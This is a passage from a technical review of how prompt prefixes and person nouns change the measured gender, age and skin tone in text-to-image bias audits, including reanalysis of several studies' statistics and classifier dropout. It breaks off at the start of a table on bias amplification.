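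Fan and colleagues did not use "a photo of" alone in any of their settings, and CLIP's templates vary the adjectives as well as the medium. The extra variety comes from using many wordings. An audit that uses one prefix throughout doesn't gain this variety, and a specific prefix such as "a headshot of" could well reduce it.

### GenEval and rewritten prompts

*GenEval* (2023) introduced a standard test of fidelity with 553 prompts that begin with "a photo of", as in "a photo of a bench". *RAISE* (2026) lists its six categories: single objects, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding (giving each object its own colour). An object detector checks the pictures, and the standard procedure, according to *ReNO*, is to average the results over four seeds.

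GenEval uses the same prefix in every prompt, so its scores can't be used to measure the prefix's effect. It checks objects, counts, colours and positions, but not whether the image is a photograph, so a cartoon bench could pass if the detector recognized it. The prefix may still raise scores indirectly if the detector works better on photographs than on drawings.

Some developers now rewrite the prompts before running the test. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training image models efficiently, includes its instructions for the language model that does the rewriting. The language model receives the list of objects, counts, colours and positions that the test requires, and must follow the list where the two differ. It must also write a prompt that the image model can render "in a way that GenEval can verify". The resulting score therefore measures the rewriter as well as the image model.

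*RAISE* scores 0.94 out of 1 on GenEval without retraining the image model, with 100% on two objects and 98% on colours. But its method combines several kinds of refinement with checks by other software, so it's unclear from the score how much comes from changing the words. To measure that, a developer would need to run the same model with the same seeds on the original and the rewritten prompts. Measuring the prefix's effect would take a third run that changed only "a photo of".

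### Photographic prefixes on newer models

Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have a different weakness from older ones. They used thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class names as prompts, and trained classifiers on the pictures. Classifiers trained on pictures from newer models, or from models with higher GenEval scores, tended to do worse on real photographs.

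In a follow-up on object detection, detectors trained on real images scored 20.2, while those trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 11.9 and those trained on pictures from Qwen-Image, an August 2025 model, scored 3.1.

The team's explanation is that newer models respond to short prompts with a narrow range of attractive pictures. Prompts that described real photographs in detail widened the range of pictures and improved their structure, but barely improved fine texture. The team did not test a photographic prefix, but if two or three sentences of description do little for texture, adding "a photo of" is unlikely to do much more.

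A prefix can still set the medium, such as painting or photograph. Eschner and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate 50 pictures each from "picture that shows a woman" and "picture that shows a man", and the painted ones were mainly of women. Because "picture" leaves the medium open, an auditor who compared the two sets would partly be comparing paintings with photographs. Replacing "picture that shows" with "a photo of" should remove most of that difference. This is probably the main reason to use a photographic prefix on current models, since they can already produce realistic pictures without one.

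### The auditor's dilemma

An auditor needs faces clear enough to label, but also wants the range of people and settings the model normally produces. The experiments on training pictures suggest that these aims conflict, although the experiments concern dogs, ships and other objects more than people. The prompt "A headshot of a mechanic" should give a usable face nearly every time, but it also excludes scenes such as a mechanic working under a car. If the model draws men and women in different settings, removing the settings could change the share of women in the pictures.

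Suppose "a headshot of" gives 95 usable faces per 100 pictures and "a photo of" gives 60. If half the people are women, the standard error of the female share is 5.1 percentage points with the headshots and 6.5 with the photos. The auditor can get the same precision from "a photo of" by generating 158 pictures instead of 100. But if the headshot prefix shifts the female share by eight percentage points, generating more headshots only measures the shifted share more precisely. In that case "a photo of" is worth the extra computation, provided that the discarded pictures don't show one gender more often than the other.

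## What a prefix does to the gender and skin tone of generated people

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that the choice of prompt changes the gender balance of generated pictures. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) mentions this in passing, and *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* reports that the share of women among generated attorneys ranged from 12% to 68% across four prompts. The words that cause the change are harder to identify because most experiments alter several at once. Very few studies vary the prefix alone, while others vary the whole template or only the noun for the person.

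### Changing only the prefix

*Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test, because it changed only one adjective in the prefix. Each prompt began with the same quality words ("high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR") and continued with "a [adjective] portrait of a [role]". The adjective was "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate", "neutral" or omitted. The roles were cardiologist, hospital director, nurse, paramedic and surgeon. The team generated 100 pictures for each combination on each of six open models, 15,000 in all, and labelled the gender of the people shown by hand. They used "a portrait of" because the bare prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group of people.

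All 3,000 pictures of nurses showed women, whatever the adjective. The table gives the average share of women for the other four roles, calculated from the team's counts.

| Model | No adjective | "aesthetic" | "beautiful" | "corporate" | "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 67% | 81% | 88% | 40% | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 6% | 12% | 47% | 4% | 9% |
| SDXL | 9% | 9% | 34% | 16% | 14% |
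| HiDream-I1-dev | 7% | 12% | 37% | 19% | 14% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 1% | 13% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

(The published counts for Stable Diffusion 3.5's "corporate" paramedics add up to 110 pictures instead of 100, so the 4% could be 7%.)

"Beautiful" raised the share of women in every model. The effect of "corporate" was less consistent than Vandewiele and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it reinforces male depictions, but compared with a plain portrait, it clearly did so only in FLUX.1-dev. In SDXL, HiDream and HunyuanImage, corporate portraits showed somewhat more women than plain ones. HiDream's hospital directors were 28% female with no adjective, 75% with "corporate" and 54% even with "neutral".

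The largest differences between prefixes for single roles far exceed sampling error, which is at most 7 percentage points for the difference between two sets of 100 pictures. With FLUX.1-dev, 95% of surgeons were female in "beautiful" portraits and 33% in "corporate" ones. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, 21% of paramedics were female with no adjective and 79% with "beautiful".

This is good evidence that a word in the prefix can change who appears in the picture, but weaker evidence about the prefixes that auditors use. "Beautiful" specifies little about medium or framing, and English speakers apply it more readily to women than to men. Although it grammatically describes the portrait, the model can easily apply it to the person. "Corporate portrait" is closer to an ordinary prefix because it names a genre of photograph, and the direction of its effect varied by model.

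The two least sensitive models, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage, both encode prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also handles images. They may be less sensitive because such an encoder treats similar wordings as near-synonyms. But the StayFair experiments found large differences between templates on FLUX.2, which also uses a Qwen encoder. The six models also ran at different guidance scales, from 1 to 8, which could explain some of the differences in their sensitivity.

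Two other experiments compare ordinary prefixes, but neither shows how large the effect typically is. The StayFair team chose its example occupations because their results differed between templates, and Gupta and Brown used "a photo of" and "a headshot of" but did not report separate results for each.

### Paintings against photographs

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how many women appear in images generated from "a photo of a lawyer" and from "an oil painting of a lawyer". Vandewiele and colleagues generated only photographs, so their results don't show whether the number of women would differ between the two.

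*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) has the closest numerical comparison. It measured the gap between the shares of women and men that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for 50 occupations, using the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". The average gap was 0.67, or about 84% one gender. For 40 prompts taken from real captions, including "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the gap was apparently 0.60, or 80% one gender. (The table prints 1.60, but this measure cannot exceed 1.) The two sets of prompts differ in occupations, settings and length as well as medium, and those other differences could account for most of the difference in the gap.

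In the same paper, asking for two people made a larger difference. The gap fell to 0.46 with the prompt "A photo of the faces of two {occupation}, two people", counting only the largest face in each picture. Wording chosen to guarantee one person per picture may therefore also affect that person's gender, though this prompt changed the number of people as well as the wording.

Eschner and colleagues also provide indirect evidence. They prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for women and men in equal numbers, and the paintings it produced were mainly of women. If a gender-neutral prompt behaved like an even mixture of those two prompts, its paintings would also be mostly of women, and a prefix that specified a painting would raise the female share. One would expect the opposite effect based on nineteenth-century portraits of lawyers. Both expectations could be right, since the model may associate a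 generic person and a lawyer with different kinds of painting.

### Changing the whole template

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, offer the broadest recent comparison of templates. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium on 20 occupations, with five templates per occupation and 20 pictures per template, for a total of 8,000 pictures. The templates were:

- "a photo of a {occupation}"
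- "a professional photograph of a {occupation} at work"
- "a realistic image of a {occupation} in a workplace setting"
- "a person working as a {occupation}"
- "a headshot of a {occupation}"

The photo and headshot templates differ only in their prefix. The other templates also change the suffix or the subject noun, and "a person working as" has no prefix.

Gupta and Brown used a program called DeepFace to label each picture by gender. Its labels matched a human reviewer's on 48 of 50 pictures, but they used a setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face. Some of the variation between templates could therefore come from pictures with no usable face.

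They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the male share across the five templates, averaged over the occupations. It rose from 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.0 in both 2.1 and SDXL, and to 13.3 in 3 Medium. They concluded that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing.

The difficulty is that 20 pictures give a noisy percentage. Even if all five templates had exactly the same effect, their measured male shares would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about

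$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}}$$

where $p$ is the true male share. This is 11.2 points when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.9 points when $p$ is 0.95. An index of 9.6 or even 13.3 is therefore not obviously a sign of sensitivity, and the paper does not test its index against chance.

The paper gives enough information for a rough test. For each model, it reports the occupations' average distance from an even split: 28.9 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 31.5 for 2.1, 32.5 for SDXL and 29.1 for 3 Medium. Putting these distances into the formula gives a ceiling on the average noise. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so subtracting the square of the ceiling from the square of the index gives a rough minimum for the real variation between templates.

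| Model | Reported index | Most that noise could add | Rough minimum of real variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| SDXL | 12.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 13.3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |

Noise could account for most, though probably not all, of the index in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Several occupations were close to 100% male and so had little noise, which puts the average noise across occupations below the ceiling. In the three later models, the templates almost certainly had a real effect.

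The rise across generations is less certain. Noise alone does not explain it, because the ceiling is the same for the oldest and newest models. But an average of 20 standard deviations, each based on five numbers, is uncertain by about one point, so the increase from 9.6 to 13.3 is probably real, but the one from 12.0 to 13.3 could easily be chance.

### Why balanced occupations look more sensitive

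Gupta and Brown also found that mostly female occupations were more sensitive to wording than mostly male ones. They suggest that the models have less stable representations of these female-dominated jobs. Noise is a simpler explanation for much of the difference.

Men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures for the ten mostly female occupations. Since men appeared in 76.4% of all the pictures, they must have appeared in about 95.2% of those for the ten mostly male occupations. The formula gives noise of 11.1 points for the mostly female occupations and 4.8 points for the mostly male ones, so the mostly female occupations would look about twice as sensitive even if no template had any effect.

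A real effect also looks larger in percentage points near an even split. Suppose a prefix doubles the odds that a picture shows a woman. An occupation that starts at 50% women rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but one that starts at 5% rises to only 9.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. If an auditor compares percentage points, the first occupation seems almost four times as sensitive, although the prefix doubled the odds for both.

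### What shared seeds do to the noise

The formula assumes that every picture is an independent draw. But Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds for all models and occupations, and presumably for each template. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the starting noise largely determines gender. If so, some seeds may tend to produce a woman whatever the template. The results for the five templates would then rise and fall together, and some of the random variation would cancel out in comparisons between templates.

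If $\rho$ is the correlation between two templates' results on the same seed, the noise in the comparison becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{20}}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ were 0.5, the noise at an even split would fall from 11.2 to 7.9 points. Real differences would then make up more of the index, so the minimums in the table would be too low. The paper does not report how often a seed gave the same gender under two templates, so $\rho$ is unknown.

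Using the same 20 seeds for every occupation can make the averaged results less reliable. If those seeds happen to give unusual results with "a headshot of", they may do so for the nurse, the judge and the mechanic alike, and adding occupations would not correct this. The paper gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for each model's overall male share, but it treats its 2,000 pictures as independent, so the true margin could be wider.

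### Changing only the noun for the person

Experiments that hold the prefix fixed show how much an apparently harmless noun can change the people depicted. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, needed pictures with reliable gender labels to test a correction for classifier errors. They prompted Stable Diffusion with "A photo with the face of", followed by one of four phrases for a person, and had people label about 2,000 pictures.

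| Phrase after "A photo with the face of" | Female share |
|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% |
| "one person" | 22.6% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% |

If the pictures were divided evenly, there were about 500 for each phrase, and the standard error of each share is around 2 points. The gap between "an individual" and "one person" could therefore be chance, but replacing "one person" with "a person" raised the female share by 32 points, which is too large to be chance. An auditor who wrote "one person" instead of "a person" to avoid group pictures would have reported a strongly male default rather than near parity.

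Large shifts also occur in much newer commercial models. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in January 2026. The prompts used four phrases for a person, had no prefix, and always ended in "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 pictures per phrase with each model and used DeepFace to estimate gender and age.

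| Phrase before "photorealistic" | GPT: female share | GPT: mean age | Gemini: female share | Gemini: mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 33.7 | 86.5% | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 32.9 | 89.8% | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 31.2 | 99.0% | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 29.0 | 99.5% | 28.5 |

GPT Image 1.5 generated mostly men for three of the phrases and mostly women for "someone". An auditor would therefore conclude that the model almost never shows women by default if they tested only "a human being", but that it favours women if they tested only "someone".

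Balestri describes the effect of wording on Gemini's results as negligible. The effect is much smaller in percentage points than it is for GPT, but the four phrases rank in the same order in both models, from fewest women to most. Gemini's pictures showed 54 men out of 400 for "a human being" and 2 out of 400 for "someone". Both models may well have the same associations, but Gemini's results are so close to 100% female that these associations can change the percentage only slightly.

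### Skin tone and age

No published experiment seems to have varied the prefix alone and measured skin tone or age. Gupta and Brown report perceived race by model and occupation, but not by template. Overall, 59.1% of their pictures showed people labelled white. Balestri's results are therefore the most useful evidence, although they concern the noun rather than the prefix.

In GPT Image 1.5, the gender mix may fully explain the differences in age between phrases. The more women a phrase produced, the younger the average person was. If the men in its pictures look 34 on average and the women 27, whatever the phrase, the gender mix alone would give average ages of 33.4 for "an individual" and 31.5 for "a person", close to the measured 32.9 and 31.2.

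The change in gender mix can't explain the change in age for Gemini. The average age of the people it depicted rose by 4.4 years between "a human being" and "someone", while the female share rose by only 13 percentage points. For the gender mix alone to raise the average that much, the men would have to be about 34 years younger than the women, which would make their average age negative. So the phrase must have changed how old people looked within at least one gender.

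Balestri measured skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), after correcting the colours for lighting. GPT's average stayed near 3.5 for every phrase, while Gemini's ranged from about 4.2 to 5.1. DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people in each model's pictures white, so most of the variation in skin tone in Gemini's pictures was among people labelled white.

Balestri suggests that gender partly explains the differences in skin tone, because the women often wear blush and warm make-up that the measurement counts as darker skin. This could explain why women measure darker than men, but it doesn't explain the effect of wording very well. In GPT's images, measured skin tone barely changed when the share of women changed by 72 percentage points. In Gemini's, the share of women changed by 13 percentage points, which could account for the 0.9-point range in skin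 tone only if women measured about seven points darker than men on a ten-point scale. The phrase may have changed the make-up or lighting within each gender, or the skin itself. A prefix that asks for a studio portrait could plausibly change measured skin tone through styling alone.

### Large shifts on one prompt, small ones on average

A much larger experiment, by contrast, found hardly any overall effect of the noun. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, such as a person mowing the lawn or a person in a church. They repeated each prompt with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague", and made 40 pictures per wording with each of five models (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion). They discarded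 pictures without a person of recognizable gender and pictures with both women and men, which left about 2.3 million.

No wording significantly favoured one gender across all the prompts. The team concluded that the choice of wording did not affect the validity of its results. (For the Stable Diffusion models only, every prompt also began with "a high-quality picture of", but this was the same for all five wordings.)

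Both findings can be true, because an average over many prompts and a shift on one prompt measure different things. The female share for prompt $i$ with wording $w$ can be written as

$$\text{female share}_{i,w} = a_i + b_w + c_{i,w}$$

Here $a_i$ is the usual share for that prompt, $b_w$ is the average effect of the wording across all prompts, and $c_{i,w}$ is the extra effect the wording has on that prompt. Girrbach and colleagues estimated $b_w$. A test of a single prompt measures $b_w$ and $c_{i,w}$ together.

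Suppose, as an invented example, that $b_w$ is zero and that $c_{i,w}$ varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. About a third of the prompts would then shift by more than 15 points, some towards women and some towards men. The average shift over 3,000 prompts would typically be less than 0.3 points in either direction. An auditor could therefore ignore the wording when measuring the overall balance, but could be badly misled by it when reporting on surgeons alone.

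The rest of the prompt matters too. In Balestri's prompts, the noun is almost the only clue to who should appear. Most of Girrbach and colleagues' prompts also name an activity, which is a much stronger clue. Averaged across the models, people playing football were about 2% female and people looking after babies about 88%. A noun has less influence when the activity already nearly determines the gender. Even an explicit instruction can fail. In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion for a monk who is Black, and all 50 pictures showed Asian monks.

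Girrbach and colleagues measured each wording against the average of all five for the same prompt, so the leans towards men and towards women must balance in total, whatever the images show. The useful result is the size and direction of each wording's lean. "An individual" leaned most towards men, while "a person" leaned towards women. The smaller studies found the same direction, Teo and colleagues in Stable Diffusion and Balestri in both commercial models. The direction seems fairly general, though its size ranges from slight to 36 points.

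Other changes of wording shift the overall balance of men and women. "Beautiful" raised the female share in all six models that Vandewiele and colleagues tested. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to compare prompts that named an occupation with prompts that described the role. Across 67 occupations, 82.1% of the pictures showed men when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described it. With only one picture per occupation and style, the 16-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the evidence is suggestive. Describing a job may also remove some of the associations attached to its title, which is a bigger change than replacing "a person" with "an individual".

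It is still unknown whether ordinary prefixes have a similar effect on most subjects, as "beautiful" does, or an effect that depends on the model and the job, as "corporate" does. Gupta and Brown's pictures could provide a first answer. For each model, 400 were made with "a photo of" and 400 with "a headshot of", for the same 20 occupations. If the pictures were independent, the standard error of the difference in female share would be at most 3.5 points, so an average shift of about seven points would be detectable. Estimates for individual occupations would be much rougher, since each has only 20 pictures per prefix.

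## How a prefix changes which images are counted

An audit can report different female shares for two prefixes even if the model draws the same mix of women and men with both. This is because the audit counts only the pictures in which a person or a program can assign a gender, and the prefix affects which pictures those are.

### Where pictures drop out

A picture may show nobody, or several people. The face may be turned away, masked, blurred or too small. Even when the face is clear, the attribute classifier may return no usable result, or one with a confidence score below the auditor's cutoff.

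In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often pictures are unusable. They made 6,000 pictures with three open models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Every prompt began with "a photo of one real person", followed by one of 100 descriptions, such as "who is a lawyer" or "with a book". The words "one real" were meant to produce a single, realistic person. Two annotators labelled every picture separately, then discussed their disagreements.

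No gender could be assigned to 12.5% of the pictures. One prompt for a cleaner produced several people, one for a loyal person produced nobody, and one for an ambitious person showed someone from behind. The share of unclear pictures was 18.3% for SDXL, 12.0% for Dreamlike and 7.2% for Stable Diffusion 3, so the same prefix can work much better on one model than another. Every prompt had the same prefix, so the study can't show how many more usable pictures a different one would give.

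Leaving out unclear pictures could make the counted share of women quite inaccurate. Of SDXL's pictures, 12.9% showed women and 68.8% showed men, so women made up 15.8% of those counted. The true share would be 31% if every unclear picture showed one woman and 13% if every one showed one man. The real range is narrower because some of those pictures show nobody.

Vandewiele and colleagues, who used "a portrait of", removed only 68 of their 15,000 pictures. The prefix probably helped, but they also used mostly newer models and less strict rules. They labelled pictures by eye and agreed on the gender of every surgeon whose mask and cap partly hid the face. A face detector might have found no face in those pictures. They generated new pictures to replace the 68, which restores the sample size but doesn't correct for selection, since the replacements also had to be usable.

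Rules for counting pictures of groups can also change the result. In their study of 3,217 prompts, Girrbach and colleagues discarded pictures that showed both women and men, but a picture of two men could still count as male. Suppose that every picture shows two people, that 40% of the people are women, and that the model draws the two independently. Then 16% of the pictures show two women, 36% show two men, and the 48% that show one of each are discarded. The counted female share is 16 out of 52, or 31%. A prefix that produced one person per picture would raise the counted share to 40% without changing the actual share of women among the people depicted.

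### When women and men drop out at different rates

For pictures of one person, the effect of dropping some of them is

$$\text{counted female share} = \frac{p\,r_f}{p\,r_f + (1-p)\,r_m}$$

Here $p$ is the true female share, and $r_f$ and $r_m$ are the fractions of female and male pictures that the audit keeps.

Suppose a model draws 40 women and 60 men for "a photo of a mechanic". Most of the women face the viewer, but many of the men are bent over an engine, so the audit keeps 90% of the women and 60% of the men. That leaves 36 of each, so women make up 50% of the counted images. With "a headshot of a mechanic", the model again draws 40 women and 60 men, but the audit keeps 95% of both. That leaves 38 women and 57 men, so women make up 40%. Women's share of the counted images falls by ten percentage points even though the model drew women equally often with both prefixes.

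The counted ratio of women to men is the true ratio multiplied by $r_f/r_m$. When $r_f$ and $r_m$ are equal, the counted share is correct on average, whether the audit keeps 95% of the pictures or 30%. The total number of discarded pictures therefore limits the size of the error but doesn't determine it.

Nobody appears to have published $r_f$ and $r_m$ for different prefixes, but the results of Lyu and colleagues show that the two rates can differ a lot in practice. They ran seven existing classifiers and their own, CLIP-Enhance, on their labelled pictures. They don't report how many women and men each classifier kept, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate, because a classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on women and on men, weighted by how many of each it kept. The second and third columns of the table come from this calculation.

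| Classifier | Clear pictures of women kept | Clear pictures of men kept | Unclear pictures removed | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Error in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 97% | −9% to −4% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19% | 19% | 98% | 94% | 100% | +9% to +27% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 74% | 63% | 45% | 37% | 96% | +5% to +14% |
| BLIP-2 | 50% | 69% | 38% | 88% | 99% | +3% to +6% |
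| MiVOLO | 99% | 99% | 15% | 81% | 99% | −3% to +1% |
| FairFace | 99% | 98% | 72% | 88% | 99% | −6% to +1% |
| Face++ (two models only) | 99% | 97% | 71% | 77% | 98% | −6% to +2% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 98% | 97% | 83% | 92% | 99% | −1% to +1% |

BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, kept about half of the clear pictures of women and 69% of the clear pictures of men, so women's share fell from 27% of all the clear pictures to 22% of the ones it kept. It also mislabelled some of the pictures of women it kept, which would lower the measured share to about 20%, not counting the unclear pictures it also labelled. Most of the other classifiers kept pictures of women and men at nearly the same rate.

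The last column shows the error in a bias score, relative to the score from human labels, across the three image models. For each prompt, the score is the gap between the numbers of men and women divided by their total, and the study averages this over all prompts. CLIP-Prob has the largest error, 27% too high on Dreamlike, although it kept women and men equally often and labelled 98% of them correctly. (It requires a detected face and a confidence of at least 0.9, following *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*.)

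Lyu and colleagues attribute CLIP-Prob's high bias score to the many clear pictures it discarded. Part of the reason is probably that the score ignores which gender is ahead, so random imbalances do not cancel out. These imbalances tend to be larger when fewer pictures are counted. For a model equally likely to draw a woman or a man, the average score is 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.38 with four. CLIP-Prob kept between three and four clear pictures out of 20. A prefix that yields few usable faces would also raise this kind of score, so a model could look more biased just because its faces were harder to see.

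A classifier that is accurate on average can also be wrong on individual prompts. MiVOLO, a program that estimates age and gender, left 85% of the unclear pictures in the count, yet it had the most accurate bias scores overall of the seven existing classifiers. FairFace was more accurate on individual prompts. On SDXL, its typical error was equivalent to about 5 percentage points in the male share, compared with about 8 for MiVOLO.

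CLIP-Enhance, which had the smallest errors on most measures, first removes pictures without a clear face. It then removes pictures in which the second-largest person is more than half the size of the largest by area, crops the rest to the main person and uses CLIP to classify that person's gender. The team tested it on the same 6,000 pictures that had guided its design, so it may be less accurate on pictures made with other prefixes.

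### Correcting for wrong labels

Dropping pictures is one source of error, and mislabelling the remaining ones is another. Teo and colleagues developed a correction for mislabelling called CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. If a classifier is right about a fraction $a_f$ of women and $a_m$ of men, the share it measures is, on average,

$$m = p\,a_f + (1-p)(1-a_m)$$

The first term is the women it labels correctly and the second is the men it labels as women. Solving for the true share gives

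$$p = \frac{m - (1-a_m)}{a_f + a_m - 1}$$

With the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", CLIP classified 20.3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures as female, while human labellers found 18.6%. Teo and colleagues estimated that CLIP correctly classified 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. Most of the pictures showed men, so mislabelling a few of them added about two points to the female share. The paper's corrected figure is 18.7%, although its printed accuracies give 18.3%. Both are much closer to the human count.

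The error can go the other way if a classifier mislabels women more often than men. With the accuracies in the table, Face++ would label 39% of the pictures as female in a set that is half women.

CLEAM needs the classifier's accuracies on the pictures being measured, and a prefix may change them, so each prefix needs its own accuracy check. In an invented example, one prefix produces headshots and another produces wide shots, and women make up 30% of the pictures in each set. On headshots, the classifier correctly classifies 98% of both women and men, so it measures 30.8% women. On wide shots, it correctly classifies 80% of women and 97% of men, so it measures 26.1%. An auditor who corrects the wide-shot figure using the headshot accuracies gets 25.1%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

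CLEAM also does not account for the pictures that the audit discarded. An auditor who knows the retention rates can apply CLEAM and then multiply the corrected odds by $r_m/r_f$ to undo the selection.

### Close-ups, wide shots and paintings

Accuracy is likely to be lower outside close-up photographs. In a wide shot the face may cover only a few pixels, and in a painting it may look unlike the faces the classifier was trained on. Gupta and Brown note that DeepFace's developers trained it mainly on real photographs. CLIP compares the whole picture with its labels unless someone crops it first, so clothes and setting could also affect the result. For example, if a nurse's uniform makes the label "female" more likely, some male nurses in wide shots would be counted as women.

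No published study seems to have compared a classifier's accuracy on the same subjects under different prefixes. Gupta and Brown's pictures include both headshots and workplace scenes, but they checked only 50 labels by hand, about ten per template, which is too few for a comparison.

The prefix may affect how accurately CLIP identifies gender. Teo and colleagues used a prefix that mentions the face and could identify the gender in 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures. When they checked CLIP against the human labels, it had correctly classified at least 99% of the women. Lyu and colleagues used a looser prefix and a larger version of CLIP, which correctly classified only 90% of the women. Framing could explain the difference, but the studies also used different image models and descriptions.

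*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) provides similar tentative evidence. Its gender classifier scored 94% on FairFace's test photographs and 100% on SDXL pictures whose prompts included "closeup headshot facing forward". However, those prompts also specified "male" or "female", which may have made the faces unusually easy to label.

Classifiers may work well on small groups once a detector has found the faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts such as "a group of three Black women" to generate pictures of two to four people, and kept only those with the right number of detected faces, 1,832 faces in all. FairFace and CLIP labelled more than 99% of these faces with the gender in the prompt, and DeepFace labelled 93%. The discarded pictures may well have been harder to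 label.

The clearest evidence that a prompt's wording can affect a classifier comes from the words "happy" and "unhappy", which have nothing to do with framing. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that DeepFace recognized 68.7% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's "happy" female faces as female but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. For another classifier, InsightFace, the figures were 84.8% and 28.5%. If DeepFace labelled every man correctly, it would count a set that was half women as 34% female with "happy" and 6% with "unhappy". Some of these errors may come from the image model, though, which could have drawn masculine-looking faces when the prompt specified an unhappy woman.

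### The classifier has a prompt too

The written labels that CLIP chooses between usually have their own prefix. Lyu and colleagues used "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and Teo and colleagues used nearly the same words. *GLEaN* (2026), a method for showing bias to the public, uses four labels for each gender, including "a photo of a man", "a portrait of a male person" and "a male face". Its creators chose CLIP over DeepFace for this task because they expected it to handle different picture styles better.

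As with CLIP's object labels, a shared prefix should mostly cancel out, but the rest of the label can matter a lot. CLIP-Uncertain uses the same CLIP model with longer labels ("a person who looks like a woman") and a third option for uncertain gender. Its accuracy on women was 37%, versus 90% with the plain labels, although the two classifiers did not keep the same pictures.

The wording of the question also affects BLIP-2's accuracy. *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, by Cho, Zala and Bansal, tested several questions and found that "the person looks like a male or a female?" gave the most accurate answers. On Adience, a collection of real face photographs, BLIP-2 identified gender correctly 82% of the time and CLIP 66%. On generated pictures, BLIP-2 agreed with a human expert 99.2% of the time, excluding pictures in which the expert found the person's gender unclear. Cho and colleagues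 therefore used BLIP-2 for their audit.

On Lyu and colleagues' pictures, the two models were much closer in overall accuracy, at 96.6% for BLIP-2 and 95.5% for CLIP. But BLIP-2 gave no usable answer for more than a third of the clear pictures, a failure that measuring accuracy alone would miss. The two studies used different versions of CLIP and slightly different questions for BLIP-2, so we can't tell from either result which model is better.

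Stable Diffusion had produced a mixture of colour and black-and-white pictures, so Teo and colleagues converted them all to greyscale before CLIP labelled them. Greyscale wouldn't make a painting look like a photograph. An auditor who compares "a photo of" with "an oil painting of" may still label both sets with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and nobody appears to have tested whether this affects the result.

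## How prefix choice distorts comparisons between data, models and mitigations

A prefix confounds a comparison when it changes along with the thing the auditor wants to compare. If one team tests an older model with "a photo of" and another tests a newer model with "a portrait of", a gap between their results could come from the models, the prefixes or both. The same problem arises when researchers compare a model with its training data, or compare its pictures before and after an attempt to remove bias.

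### A model against its training data

Training captions rarely read like an auditor's prompts, so comparing training images with generated ones nearly always means comparing two kinds of text as well. In the main study of this problem, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 to generate 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts. For each occupation, they also sampled 500 training captions that contained its name and took the matching images. In both sets, they counted only images with a single detected face and a gender label that CLIP gave a probability of at least 0.9.

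For each occupation, they then calculated

$$\text{amplification} = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. A positive number means that the generated images are further from an even split. They dropped any occupation that was mostly male in one set and mostly female in the other, because a reversal is not an exaggeration.

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second and third columns come from adding up the paper's figures for individual occupations.

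| Prompt | Average female share, all 62 occupations | Occupations dropped | Amplification, all captions | Amplification, matched captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
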